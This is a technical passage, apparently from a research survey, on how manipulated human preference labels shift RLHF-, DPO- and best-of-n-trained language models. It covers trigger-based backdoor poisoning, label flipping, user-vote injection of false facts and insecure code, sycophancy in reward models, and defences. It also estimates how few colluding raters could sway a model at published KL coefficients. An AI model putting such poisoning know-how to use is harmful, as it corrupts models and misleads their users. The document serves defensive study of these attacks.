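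Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that any strategyproof method, meaning one that removes the incentive to manipulate, achieves at most 1/k of the best possible welfare in the worst case. They prove this by treating responses as candidates in an election. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a strategyproof voting rule that can elect at least three different candidates must be a dictatorship, which always follows the same voter.

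Suppose each rater values their own favorite at 1, a shared second choice at just under 1, and everything else at almost nothing. The dictator's favorite then has a total value of about 1, compared with almost k for the shared second choice.

The limit also holds for methods that choose at random, so adding a KL penalty can't avoid it. Training becomes exactly strategyproof as β goes to infinity, but only because the policy then matches the reference policy regardless of what the raters report, and the reference policy may be terrible by their standards. A finite β can instead offer approximate strategyproofness, in which raters gain little by lying.

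### Privacy as a limit on lying

Differential privacy limits how much any single record in a dataset can affect an algorithm's output. An algorithm is ε-differentially private if changing one record multiplies the probability of any output by at most exp(ε). The exponential mechanism is a standard way to achieve this. It scores each possible output and samples one with probability proportional to exp(score/β), where β is set according to how much one record can change a score. This sampling distribution is the KL-regularized optimum with a uniform reference policy.

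McSherry and Talwar (2007) introduced the mechanism in *Mechanism Design via Differential Privacy* and showed that it is approximately truthful. If changing a report multiplies every output's probability by at most exp(ε), and the participant's utility is never negative, then the change also multiplies their expected utility by at most exp(ε). For small ε, lying therefore raises a participant's expected utility by at most a fraction of about ε.

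*KL-regularization Itself is Differentially Private in Bandits and RLHF* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) proves that the privacy guarantee holds for any reference policy. If one record can change any response's reward by at most c, a response sampled from the optimal policy is 2c/β-differentially private. The odds multiplier gives the same bound, because one response's reward can rise by c while another's falls by c, which shifts the difference between them by 2c.

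Suppose 1,000 raters each report a reward between 0 and 1 for every response, and the developer averages their reports. One rater can then move a response's average by at most 0.001. At β = 0.01, ε is 0.2, so lying raises a rater's expected utility by at most 22%. The tanh ceiling is tighter here, at 5% of the full utility range.

The loss in quality can also be small. The average reward falls short of the best response's reward by at most β log(1/q), where q is the best response's probability under the reference policy. For q = 1%, that is 0.046. This doesn't contradict the 1/k theorem, which concerns methods that remove all gain from lying. But the quality guarantee is useful only if the reference policy already gives good responses reasonably often.

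For reward models trained on comparisons, the guarantee of Zhang and colleagues is weaker. It protects single labels, assumes linear rewards and requires comparisons that cover every direction of the feature space. Under these assumptions, ε is at most

(2 + 2 exp(2B)) × c₁ d / (nβ)

where n is the number of comparisons, d the number of features, B a bound on the size of the reward parameters and c₁ a constant that measures coverage. With B = 1, c₁ = 1, 100 features and 100,000 comparisons, ε is 0.17 at β = 0.1, so one false label can raise the manipulator's utility by at most 18%. At β = 0.01, the bound allows a fivefold increase.

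A real rater supplies many labels, and ε grows in proportion to their number. For a rater with 100 labels at β = 0.1, ε is 17, which rules out practically nothing. ε grows in the same way when raters collude.

The theorem also assumes that the policy is exactly optimal. A policy that is only close to the optimum increases ε by an amount that depends on the largest log-ratio between the two policies. The theorem covers only one sampled response, and privacy weakens with every further response an observer sees. The restriction to one response doesn't matter for incentives, since a rater who cares about average utility faces the same limit on every answer.

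### When a KL limit makes honest disagreement worse

Training can go wrong even with honest labels when raters want different things. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) measures this by distortion, the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that training delivers. Each user's choices follow a separate Bradley–Terry model. Here, b denotes how sharply those choices respond to differences in utility. The paper calls this parameter β, but it is not the KL coefficient.

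Some distortion is unavoidable. Suppose a small minority values one response at 1, the majority slightly prefers every other response, and the groups are sized so that either response is equally likely to win any comparison. When each user supplies only one comparison, no method can identify the minority's favorite. For b = 5, that response can be worth 2.5 times as much, on average, as the others. Responses with nearly tied scores, where manipulation works best, can therefore differ greatly in value.

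Without a KL limit, the distortion of RLHF is at most about b²/4 for large b, and at most 6.4 at b = 5. With a limit on the KL divergence, the distortion can grow exponentially in b. In the paper's example, users like response Z best, but the reference policy almost never gives it and splits its probability between X and Y. The majority gets a little utility from X and none from Y, while a tiny minority loves Y. Almost all comparisons are between Z and either X or Y. X and Y usually lose, but the minority's votes let Y win slightly more often than X, so the reward model ranks Y above X. With no limit, this error is harmless because the policy moves to Z. A limit of log 2 nats prevents the policy from moving to Z but allows it to move entirely to Y.

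Raters who lie could have the same effect as the minority. With b = 5, the honest majority picks X over Z 1.8% of the time and Y over Z 0.7% of the time. If 1.2% of the labels come from raters who always choose Y over Z and Z over X, Y moves ahead of X.

The result for a KL limit also holds for a KL penalty, because each KL-regularized policy has the highest reward of any policy that is no farther from the reference. So a larger β isn't always safer, since it can confine the policy to responses that rank low in the comparison data. The example requires comparison data that are very different from the reference policy's outputs, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be when the two match.

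They also analyse Nash learning from human feedback, which replaces the single reward with a game between two policies and selects a policy that no other policy within the KL limit beats on average. Its distortion is at most 2.5 at b = 5, whatever the KL limit, and no method can guarantee a lower distortion from one comparison per user. But the theorem assumes honest labels, so it doesn't guarantee this bound when raters label strategically.

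### Taking the median of the raters

The remaining remedies change the reward or the way the developer combines reports. Kleine Buening and colleagues propose fitting a separate reward to each rater and taking the median of each parameter. If a rater's true value is above the median, reporting an even higher value doesn't move the median. The method also allows for estimation error by choosing the policy that does best under the least favorable rewards consistent with the data.

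A rater's gain from lying is then at most proportional to √(d/n), where n is now the number of labels per rater. The constant depends on how well those labels cover the possible policies. The welfare loss is of order √(d/k) + k√(d/n), so it is small only if there are many more raters (k) than features (d) and each rater supplies many more than k²d labels. With 10 features and 1,000 raters, k²d is 10 million.

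The method also works only if the developer can set the average level of each feature independently of the others. The developer couldn't do this if, for example, longer answers were always more cautious.

The proof of strategyproofness relies on having no KL penalty. Without one, only the sign of each median matters, and the policy pushes each feature as far as possible in that direction. Adding a penalty makes the size of the median matter too, so the median rater can gain by exaggerating.

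Suppose three raters value a feature at 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, and the reference policy gives responses with feature values of −1 and +1 equally often. The feature's average under the best policy is tanh(median/β), where the median is taken over the values the raters report. If the middle rater claims 0.6 or more, the median rises from 0.2 to 0.6. The feature's average then rises from 0.20 to 0.54 at β = 1, but it rises only from 0.96 to 1.00 at β = 0.1. With this remedy, stronger regularization can therefore increase what a rater gains by lying.

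### Charging for influence

Sun and colleagues restore honest reporting by charging each group for the harm that its report does to the others. The developer trains one model with all groups and another without the group in question. The charge is the difference in how well the two models serve the other groups, after subtracting the penalty for each model. Honest reporting is then best for every group whatever the others do, and no honest group ends up with negative utility.

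In the earlier example with two raters at β = 0.1, lying raises rater 1's expected utility from 0.519 to 0.731. It also raises their charge from 0.012 to 0.436, so their utility after payment falls from 0.507 to 0.295.

This takes one extra training run per group. Sun and colleagues suggest two shortcuts. Using saved checkpoints from the main run requires no extra training but gives up the strict guarantee. Stopping the extra runs early keeps the guarantee, but the developer may have to pay some groups. They prove that for KL-regularized training, every other payment rule that makes honesty optimal differs from this one only by an amount that doesn't depend on the group's own report, so no rule takes fundamentally less computation.

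Under this scheme, if the developer reads each reward with an error of at most e, a group of w people can gain at most 2we by lying. In tests with Llama 2 7B, groups that exaggerated their size or their disagreement got a model they liked better, but the charges outweighed the benefit. The candidates in these tests were blends of trained models, which took less computation than training a new model for every report.

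Soumalias, Curry and Seuken (2024), in *Truthful Aggregation of LLMs with an Application to Online Advertising*, avoid retraining altogether. In their auction, MOSAIC, advertisers report how much they value each of a set of candidate replies. The system then draws one reply, with weights that approach the KL-regularized optimum as the number of candidates grows (their τ is β). An honest advertiser's expected utility after payment is

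β log Σ π₋ᵢ(y) exp(uᵢ(y)/β), summed over the candidates

where π₋ᵢ is the distribution that would have resulted without that advertiser and uᵢ is the advertiser's value for each reply. Honesty is optimal for any set of candidates, however small. The charges of Sun and colleagues, by contrast, rely on finding the true optimum.

In experiments, 20 candidates were enough to come close to the optimum, using about as much compute as five ordinary queries. However, the auction can't guarantee that every advertiser benefits from taking part, because some replies may be worse for an advertiser than the unmodified model's reply.

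Both schemes need participants who can pay, so they are awkward to use with hired raters and useless against anonymous saboteurs. They also don't prevent participants from buying influence. A shoe company that places a high value on being recommended will report that value honestly, pay, and be recommended.

### Correcting a known bias

If the developer knows which behaviour to protect against, they can subtract a penalty from the reward of every response that shows it. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest sufficient penalty for sycophancy. They look for the policy closest in KL divergence to the ordinary optimum, among those that agree with a user's false belief no more often than the reference policy does. Their Theorem 6 shows that this policy is unique, and that the developer can obtain it by subtracting

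max{ 0, β log(m₁/m₀) }

from the reward of each agreeing response, where m₁ and m₀ are the averages of exp(r/β) among agreeing and other responses. The derivation works for any feature that a response either has or lacks.

Suppose all responses tie under honest labels. If manipulation raises the reward of every brand-naming response by 0.12, the formula gives a penalty of 0.12 for every β. If it instead raises the reward of half of them by 0.24, the penalty is 0.127 at β = 1 and 0.206 at β = 0.05. A developer who changes β therefore has to recalculate the penalty.

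Comparing with the reference policy is also a weakness. In the original shoe example, the brand starts at 20% and falls to 13.3% under honest training and 14.8% under manipulated training. Since 14.8% is below 20%, the penalty is zero and the manipulator keeps the whole gain. In other cases, the correction would cancel an increase that honest raters wanted.

In practice the method needs a reliable detector of the behaviour, and the model may learn to exploit the detector's mistakes during training. Calculating a penalty for every prompt takes a lot of computation, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single average penalty. They cite earlier work in which subtracting an agreement score reduced sycophancy under best-of-n, but they didn't test whether their minimal correction preserves more of the benefits of training than a cruder one.

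### Discounting uncertain rewards

Without knowing the target of a manipulation, a developer can still distrust rewards that look uncertain. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, replace the single score with a probability distribution over scores, obtained for instance from an ensemble of reward models. They then train on the pessimistic reward

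−β log E[ exp(−r/β) ]

where the average runs over the possible scores of one response. For normally distributed scores with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this equals μ − σ²/(2β). The deduction grows as β shrinks, so it is largest where training amplifies errors most. As β approaches zero, the formula gives the lowest score in the ensemble, and for large β it gives the average. Using the same β for the penalty and the pessimism is a convenience, and the authors note that the two could differ.

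The exact formula can work very well against a planted high score. Suppose the developer trains ten reward models on separate groups of raters, and false labels reach only one of them. That model scores the favored response 1.2, while the other nine score it 0, the same as every other response. The average score is 0.12, which would multiply the response's odds by about 403 at β = 0.02. Under the pessimistic reward, the multiplier can't exceed 10/9 for any β, because nine of the ten models still score the response 0.

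Pessimism makes planted low scores more damaging. If the one corrupted model instead scores a rival response 1.2 too low, averaging cuts the rival's weight to 30% of its honest value at β = 0.1, while the pessimistic reward cuts it to 0.006%. A manipulator who knows about the pessimism would therefore try to lower the scores of rival responses.

The simpler formula μ − σ²/(2β) can give a value lower than any model's score. For the ensemble with the planted high score, at β = 0.1, it gives −0.6, although no model gave a score below 0. Hahami and colleagues still recommend it as the default for small ensembles, because they estimate the finer details of a distribution poorly. With five models, even the variance estimate is typically off by about 71%.

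The ensemble also has to disagree about the manipulated response. If all ten models learn from the same labels, each raises the favored response's reward by 0.12, so the pessimistic reward also rises by 0.12. Training each model on labels from different raters prevents this, but leaves each model with a tenth of the data.

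## Experiments: training and selecting with manipulated or biased preferences

The odds formula assumes that the scores fit the labels exactly and that training fully optimizes the policy against those scores. In practice, both the fit and the optimization are imperfect. Researchers have therefore altered part of a preference dataset, or found a bias already in it, and measured how the resulting model behaves.

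### Training at different values of β

In *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) varied β directly. They used DPO to train the open model Llama 2 7B on about 42,500 comparisons meant to teach harmlessness. In 4% or 5% of the comparisons, they reversed the label and added a fixed marker, called a trigger, to the prompt. A successful attack makes the model answer harmfully when the trigger is present and normally otherwise. To measure the harm, they used a reward model trained on unaltered labels to score answers to 200 test prompts, with and without the trigger.

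The attack worked better at lower β, which the researchers attribute to the model's greater freedom to move away from the reference policy. They plot this result but do not fit a curve to it.

The formulas predict this direction for an attack with a trigger. Honest raters never see a prompt that contains the trigger, so every label on such prompts favors the harmful answer. Once the model learns to recognize the trigger, the shift can exceed the honest gap. When it does, the manipulator's gain rises as β falls.

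Without a trigger, reversed labels can have a smaller predicted effect when KL regularization is weaker. Suppose honest raters choose the safer of two answers 90% of the time, and someone reverses a random 4% of the labels. The safer answer then wins 86.8% of comparisons, and its reward lead falls from 2.20 to 1.88. If the reference policy gives both answers equally often, the harmful answer's probability rises by 3.2 percentage points at β = 1 but stays below one in 100 million at β = 0.1. Random reversals cannot change which answer ranks first until they reach half of the labels.

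Pathmanathan and colleagues varied β only for the attack with a trigger, so they did not test this second prediction. At β = 0.1, they found that plain label reversal takes far more data than the attack with a trigger. In a test on Mistral 7B, another open model, reversing a carefully chosen 25% of the labels had about the same effect as reversing a random 50%. Reversing a random half makes the labels random, so training on them teaches the model no preference for harmless answers. The researchers consider even 25% impractical for a real attacker.

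The length of training also mattered. With a random 5% of comparisons altered and β fixed at 0.1, the gap in harm score between triggered and ordinary answers grew from 2.12 after two passes through the data to 4.26 after five, so the model had not reached an optimum after two passes. DPO may have no finite optimum on such data, because a comparison with a single label has a recorded win rate of 100%, which no finite score difference fits exactly. Changing β for a fixed number of passes therefore changes both the target of training and how close the model gets to it. Kruzhilov found that a smaller β also shrinks DPO's updates, which suggests that faster training does not explain the greater vulnerability at low β.

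The formulas also imply that DPO and RLHF with a separate reward model respond the same way to the same false labels. When a random 10% of the data was altered and β was 0.1, Pathmanathan and colleagues found similar harm under DPO and PPO (proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm for RLHF).

DPO and PPO differed when the attacker chose which labels to reverse. In DPO with a trigger, reversing a well-chosen 0.5% of the comparisons (about 212) raised the average harm rating to 3.42 on a five-point scale after five passes. Reversing a random 0.5% gave 2.26, and it took a random 4% to reach 3.43. Earlier work on PPO found no such advantage from choosing comparisons by their difference in reward. The researchers suspect that training in two stages, first a reward model and then a policy, makes such targeting harder.

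### Repeated selection from 32 responses

Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied selection instead of a KL penalty in *Best-of-Venom*. They tried to make a model mention one of six entities, such as Coca Cola, Pfizer or refugees, favorably or unfavorably. They used two datasets, HH-RLHF (conversations with an assistant) and SHP (answers from Reddit), which gave 24 settings, none with a trigger.

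In each setting they added comparisons that favored the planted mention, equal to 4.6% of the original comparisons in HH-RLHF and 1% in SHP. They also put planted replies among the examples that first taught the model to answer. They then ran three rounds of best-of-32, in which the model wrote 32 replies to every prompt, the manipulated reward model picked one, and the model trained on the picks.

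The table gives the percentage of replies that mentioned the name in the intended way. The first four rows are averages over the six names, and the others are the six settings in which the attack failed.

| Setting | Before selection | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, favorable, average | 9.6 | 56.7 | 95.2 | 99.8 |
| HH-RLHF, unfavorable, average | 1.3 | 4.5 | 15.8 | 32.8 |
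| SHP, favorable, average | 19.3 | 63.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| SHP, unfavorable, average | 6.3 | 11.2 | 11.9 | 13.5 |
| HH-RLHF, Pfizer, unfavorable | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| HH-RLHF, refugees, unfavorable | 0.3 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.9 |
| SHP, Coca Cola, favorable | 3.2 | 3.8 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| SHP, Coca Cola, unfavorable | 3.8 | 4.4 | 3.8 | 2.8 |
| SHP, Planned Parenthood, unfavorable | 2.7 | 3.4 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
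| SHP, Shell, unfavorable | 5.3 | 6.6 | 4.0 | 3.0 |

After one round, the share of responses with the planted content had at least doubled in 16 of the 24 settings. Baumgärtner and colleagues count 18 settings as successes because the share tended to rise and reached at least 10% by the third round. In nine of the twelve favorable settings it passed 95%, so the model was mentioning the name even when it was irrelevant to the question.

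If planted replies always ranked first, best-of-32 selection would raise their share from p to 1 − (1 − p)^32. Favorable mentions of refugees in HH-RLHF started at 3.1%, so one round would have raised them to 63%. They actually reached 20.2%, 78.6% and 99.7% over the three rounds. So either the planted replies did not always rank first, or the model imitated the selected replies imperfectly.

The starting frequency of the planted content mattered, as the formula implies. The attack failed in only six settings, and in all of them that frequency was 5.3% or lower.

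Manipulation can also fail despite a high win rate. For favorable mentions of Coca Cola in SHP, the manipulated reward model scored the planted reply above the dataset's preferred reply in 94.0% of test pairs, yet three rounds of selection raised the share of such replies only from 3.2% to 6.1%. To be selected, a reply has to beat the best of 31 others, which is much harder than beating one typical reply. In three of the unfavorable SHP settings, the share rose in the first round and then fell below its starting point. In theory, a few rival responses with extremely high scores can cause a similar reversal, but the study did not investigate the cause.

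Ordinary accuracy tests would have missed the manipulation, because the clean and manipulated reward models both agreed with the human label on 71.8% of unaltered HH-RLHF comparisons. When the researchers used a second reward model, trained on clean data, to rank the manipulated model's replies, it rarely picked planted content until most of the replies contained it. This supports the prediction that selecting with an independent reward model blocks the amplification. However, the researchers only reranked existing replies and did not continue training on the ones the clean reward model picked.

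All 24 settings used the same 11-billion-parameter language model and the same value of n. The planted replies in the initial training examples also raised the starting frequency, so the results do not isolate the effect of the reward model. Another language model classified each mention as favorable or not, and its labels matched the researchers' in 90.2% of the cases they checked.

### Random label noise

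Label errors can do damage even when they don't favor any particular response. *Evaluation of Best-of-N Sampling Strategies for Language Model Alignment* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Dubois and colleagues in which 25% of the labels were noise and the quality of best-of-n fell once n exceeded 16. Ichihara and colleagues describe 25% as the level of disagreement seen in real preference annotation.

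This decline should not happen with unlimited data. If every label has a 25% chance of being reversed, a response that honest raters prefer 90% of the time still wins 70% of its comparisons, and one that they prefer 60% of the time still wins 55%. The noise doesn't change the ranking, and best-of-n depends only on the ranking. The decline therefore probably comes from limited data. Noise leaves random errors in the fitted scores, and a larger n makes it more likely that the selected response has a score that is much too high.

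Training with a KL penalty would respond differently, because it depends on the size of score differences. In these two examples, noise divides the score difference by 2.6 and by 2.0, which has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by those amounts. The noise also weakens the influence of honest feedback.

### Rewards that favor agreement

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory of sycophancy on reward models that nobody had manipulated. They used factual questions in which the user either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt they generated 128 responses, instructing the model to side with the user in half of them and to stick to the facts in the other half. They scored the responses with three public reward models trained on human comparisons.

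The agreeing responses had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the prompts. The rate was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest. It was slightly higher when the user challenged the model's answer than when the user tentatively suggested an answer.

The researchers next divided the prompts by whether agreement or correction scored higher on average, and applied best-of-n to a different language model. Sycophancy increased with n on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and decreased on the others.

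This result is partly unavoidable because best-of-n returns whichever response the reward model scores highest. But the division was based on average scores for responses that other models wrote on request, while selection depends on the top scores among a new model's own responses. A few exceptional responses could have reversed the direction, which is possible under the covariance theorems. In these tests, the averages still predicted the direction well enough.

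The researchers warn that the instructions may also have changed the style of the responses, and they did not control for length or tone. A reward model that rewards an encouraging or confident tone could score agreement higher because of its tone.

Their evidence on training is more limited. A public model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the model it started from. The comparison covers one pair of models and doesn't vary β, so at most it shows the direction of the effect. It also measures the change from the starting model, whereas a policy gain is the change from what honest feedback would have produced.

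### Votes from ordinary users

Raters and saboteurs can alter a dataset directly, but most chatbot users can only write prompts and vote on the answers. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) tested whether such users can plant false information in a model. Their main experiments trained Zephyr 7B, an open chat model, with KTO (Kahneman–Tversky optimization), a method related to DPO that learns from upvotes and downvotes on individual answers instead of from pairs of answers. They fixed β at 0.1 and usually trained on 2,000 examples, of which 10% were planted.

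To measure an upper bound, they first wrote false statements, for example about an animal that does not exist, directly into the training data as approved answers. No ordinary user has this access. The trained model chose the false statement in 97% of two-option questions and repeated it in 93% of open-ended answers. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed, from 63.2% to 62.9%.

In the realistic version, the user had to lead the model to produce the false statement some of the time and then upvote it. On two-option questions about the invented animal, how often the model chose the false statement rose from 5% to 51%, or to 65% when the prompts also contained the question the attacker wanted to influence. For false financial news, the rate rose from 34% to 80.7%.

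When the model could answer freely, the attack mostly failed. With up to 5,000 examples, up to 40% of them planted, the model kept to its original answers about the animal and the news. In a preliminary run with 10,000 examples, half of them planted, 16% of answers contained the planted content. Insecure code was the exception. With only 10% of 2,000 examples planted, 60% of the model's solutions contained the security flaw the attacker wanted.

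Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make an existing habit more common than to introduce a concept that contradicts the model's existing knowledge. The odds formula implies the same ordering, because a reward shift multiplies the odds that a response already has. A familiar coding shortcut therefore needs a much smaller shift to become common than a claim the model would almost never make. A two-option question excludes all other answers, so a shift large enough to decide between two statements may have little visible effect in open-ended responses.

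The effect was much weaker with DPO, at 11% for two-option questions and 5% for open-ended answers. The researchers call these results comparable to KTO's, although KTO had reached 51–65% on the two-option questions. The KTO runs used a β of 0.1 and the paper reports no other value, so the experiments don't show how regularization changes the attack.

### The amount of manipulated data

*POISONBENCH* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared 22 language models under the same attacks, mainly using DPO. One attack altered 3% of the HH-RLHF comparisons so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. The other altered 5% of a second dataset so that the trigger would make the model less helpful, truthful, honest or obedient to instructions.

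With the same 3% of data, the results of the first attack varied widely across models and targets. Averaged over the four targets, the trigger increased the frequency of the mention by less than 1 percentage point in Yi-1.5-9B but by 82 points in Qwen-1.5-14B. In Llama 2 7B, the increase was 4 points for Tesla and 96 for Trump. Larger models were not reliably safer. Among the Qwen-2.5 models, the average increase was 31 points at 7 billion parameters, 78 at 14 billion and 54 at 32 billion.

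The share of altered data alone is therefore a poor predictor of how much a model's behavior will change. In the formula, models trained on the same labels can differ in how often they gave the planted response to begin with and in how large a reward shift they learn. Fu and colleagues did not separate these two causes.

They also report that the effect of an attack has a log-linear relationship with the share of altered data, and warn that small shares can therefore cause large changes. The odds formula can produce such a relationship. If a response is rare and false labels are few, the reward shift grows roughly in proportion to the share of false labels, and the logarithm of the response's probability grows in proportion to the shift. The finding is compatible with the formula but doesn't test it, because this reasoning assumes that the same prompts receive both false and honest labels.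 Prompts with a trigger receive only false labels, so adding more of them mainly helps the model learn what the trigger means.

Hillel and colleagues found that the number of planted votes mattered more than their share of the dataset. In the financial news experiment, 100 planted examples among 10,000 ordinary ones still led the model to choose the false statement 73% of the time. The ordinary examples were about other subjects, so nearly all the feedback on the targeted question came from the attacker, however large the rest of the dataset was. The result is therefore compatible with the earlier calculation, in which the effect depends on the fraction of false labels, if that fraction is measured on the targeted question alone.

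The attack's effect therefore depends on the attacker's share of the labels that affect the targeted answer. If a rater promotes a well-known shoe, the data would also contain many honest comparisons of shoe advice, but it might contain none relevant to an obscure product.

Baumgärtner and colleagues found that reducing the amount of planted data affected the reward model more in SHP than in HH-RLHF. Halving the added comparisons in HH-RLHF slightly reduced how often the model scored planted replies above the dataset's preferred ones (from 87.8% to 86.2%). In SHP, cutting the comparisons from 3,500 to 2,000 lowered the figure from 89.8% to 78.7%.

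### How the results compare with the formulas

The experiments mostly support the predicted directions. They say much less about the predicted sizes.

| Prediction | Closest test | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Selection favors the behavior that scores higher | Shapira and colleagues, with prompts divided by average score | Whether the direction reverses at very large n |
| More selection strengthens a manipulation that ranks high enough | Baumgärtner and colleagues, over three rounds | The effect of n alone, since the model also retrained each round |
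| A smaller β helps the manipulator if the shift exceeds the honest gap | Pathmanathan and colleagues, with a trigger | How fast the gain grows |
| A smaller β hurts the manipulator if honest raters clearly prefer the rival | None of these experiments | Whether the effect occurs in trained models |
| The log-odds change by δ/β | None of these experiments | Whether the growth is exponential |

The β experiment cannot test the exponential form, because it measured average harm scores, not the probability of a particular response, and did not measure the reward shift separately. A proper test would train one reward model on honest labels and another on manipulated labels, and measure δ as the difference between their rewards. It would then train a policy against each reward model at several values of β and compare the two policies at each value. If δ is 0.12, the log-odds of the favored response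 should differ by 0.3 at β = 0.4, by 0.6 at β = 0.2 and by 1.2 at β = 0.1. A response with a 5% probability under honest training would then have a probability of 6.6%, 8.8% and 14.9%, respectively, under manipulated training. If training stops well short of the optimum, the differences at small β should be smaller than these.

To test the near-tie effect, an experiment would have to group prompts by how evenly honest raters split. The study of sycophancy came closest, but it grouped prompts by which response scored higher, not by how much. When β is already small, reducing it further should raise the manipulator's gain in near-ties but lower it where honest raters clearly prefer one response. These effects could cancel out in an experiment that reports only the average over all prompts, so that β appears to have almost no effect.

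In the DPO experiments of Pathmanathan and colleagues, the most effective labels to reverse were not near-ties. This does not contradict the prediction, because the near-tie effect is about how much the output changes once the reward has shifted by a given amount, whereas their result concerns how much the model learns from each false label.

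## Observation: the penalties used in real training and a deployed failure

False labels that move an even split to 53% barely change a model's answers at β = 1 but can determine them at β = 0.02. Which case is closer to practice depends on the coefficients developers choose and the scale of their rewards, both of which are given in several published recipes.

### Training on human preferences

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues used a fixed β of 0.1 on news articles and 0.03 on Reddit posts. For their writing-style tasks, they set a target divergence of 6 nats for vivid description and 10 nats for positive sentiment, and used an automatic controller to adjust β. At each update, the controller compared the current divergence with the target and changed β by at most 2%, raising it if the divergence was above the target.

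OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, with β = 0.02. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), its rewards were in log-odds units, adjusted only by a constant. The researchers found that coefficients of 0 and 2 both gave poor results, and that the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02.

In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers used a lower KL coefficient, 0.001, with the raw score of their reward model, and wrote that the penalty "might actually be wholly unnecessary". The divergence typically stayed below 100 nats, so the penalty subtracted less than 0.1 units of reward, which is smaller than the 0.12 units that three points of label share correspond to.

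Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) used a KL coefficient of 0.01 for the two smaller models and 0.005 for the two larger ones, after standardizing the reward scores. Very small values are still in use. *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?* (2026) used a fixed coefficient of 0.001, with Anthropic's public preference data and a public reward model from Skywork.

| Training run | Year | β | Reward scale |
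|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, news summaries | 2019 | 0.1 | Variance of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, Reddit summaries | 2019 | 0.03 | Variance of 1 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, writing style | 2019 | Adjusted to reach 6 or 10 nats | Variance of 1 |
| InstructGPT | 2022 | 0.02 | Log-odds, shifted by a constant |
| Anthropic's assistant | 2022 | 0.001 | Raw reward model score |
| Llama 2, 7B and 13B | 2023 | 0.01 | Standardized |
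| Llama 2, 34B and 70B | 2023 | 0.005 | Standardized |

InstructGPT is the easiest case to put into the odds formula, because its rewards kept their log-odds units. A shift of 0.12 multiplies the favored response's odds by exp(0.12/0.02) = 403. A response that would have had a probability of 5% under honest training then has a probability of 95.5%. (The formula applies to the version trained only with the reward and the KL penalty. The main InstructGPT models also kept learning from ordinary text, which pulled them further towards their earlier behavior.)

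OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to write and compare answers. If honest raters split evenly, people who always vote for the favored response would need to supply 6% of the labels to produce this shift. If every contractor labels the same amount, that is two or three of them. They would also have had to pass OpenAI's screening test, which measured agreement with the researchers' rankings.

OpenAI checked whether its reward models depended on who had supplied the labels. Reward models trained on labels from four fifths of the labelers predicted the preferences of the remaining fifth 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the labelers they were trained on. This makes a large general bias unlikely, but a bias about one product or one political question would barely change an average over all prompts.

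### Training on checkable answers

For mathematics and programming, developers often replace the reward model with a program that checks the answer. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, reports that many recipes for reasoning models have no KL penalty, and that the penalty is also disappearing from the training of tool-using agents. His examples from 2026 include GLM-5, whose developers removed the penalty so that the model would improve faster, and the Kimi models from K2 to K3, which were trained without a reference policy.

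Lambert and his co-workers developed TMax, a recipe for agents that work in a computer terminal. They found that a small KL penalty made training collapses less severe but lowered the reward, so they set β to zero. An earlier run on the open model OLMo-2 7B, rewarded for verifiably correct answers, also used a β of zero and looked healthy over about a million attempts. The Allen Institute for AI's training code, open-instruct, keeps the penalty, with β set to 0.05.

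A β of zero in such a recipe doesn't give raters unlimited influence, because their preferences don't enter the reward. Lambert explains the change by saying that checkable rewards are much less prone to overoptimization than reward models. Using the same setting with a reward model trained on human comparisons is dangerous, because the ceiling of tanh(δ/(4β)) no longer rules anything out.

Newer methods instead limit the difference between the model in training and the slightly older copy that generates its samples. The two can drift apart when training runs on many machines at once. This limit keeps individual updates stable but doesn't restrict the total distance from the starting model, so the effect of a reward shift can keep accumulating as long as training continues.

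### Why the stated β can mislead

The multiplier of 403 assumes that training reaches the optimum. Real runs stop earlier. To see how much this matters, suppose that each update multiplies every response's probability by the exponential of its reward times a small step size, and then rescales. This is an idealized version of policy training. Let T be the number of updates times the step size. Without a penalty, the policy after T is exactly the KL-regularized optimum for β = 1/T. With a penalty, it is the optimum for

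effective β = β / (1 − exp(−βT))

The table applies this to a run with T = 20, a value chosen for illustration.

| Stated β | Effective β | Multiplier for a shift of 0.12 at the stated β | Multiplier at the effective β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.050 | Unlimited | 11.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.0505 | 10⁵² | 10.8 |
| 0.02 | 0.061 | 403 | 7.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.116 | 3.3 | 2.8 |

When the stated β is well below 1/T, the manipulator's influence depends on the length of training and hardly at all on β. This probably applies to Llama 2, because Meta trained it for only 200 to 400 iterations and used held-out prompts to decide when to stop.

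Anthropic's figures support the same conclusion. If scores under the reference policy followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the optimum for β = 0.001 would lie 500,000 nats away, not under 100. Real scores can't stay normal that far out, but the gap is too large for this to matter much. Under the same assumption, a divergence of 100 nats corresponds to an effective β of about 0.07 and a multiplier of 5.5. That would raise a response's probability from 5% to 22%, still a large gain from three points of label share.

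Ziegler and colleagues measured the shortfall directly on a small model. They estimated the best possible reward at each KL divergence by drawing many samples from the reference policy and reweighting them. After two million training samples, the policy's reward was still clearly below that optimum, though longer training closed most of the gap.

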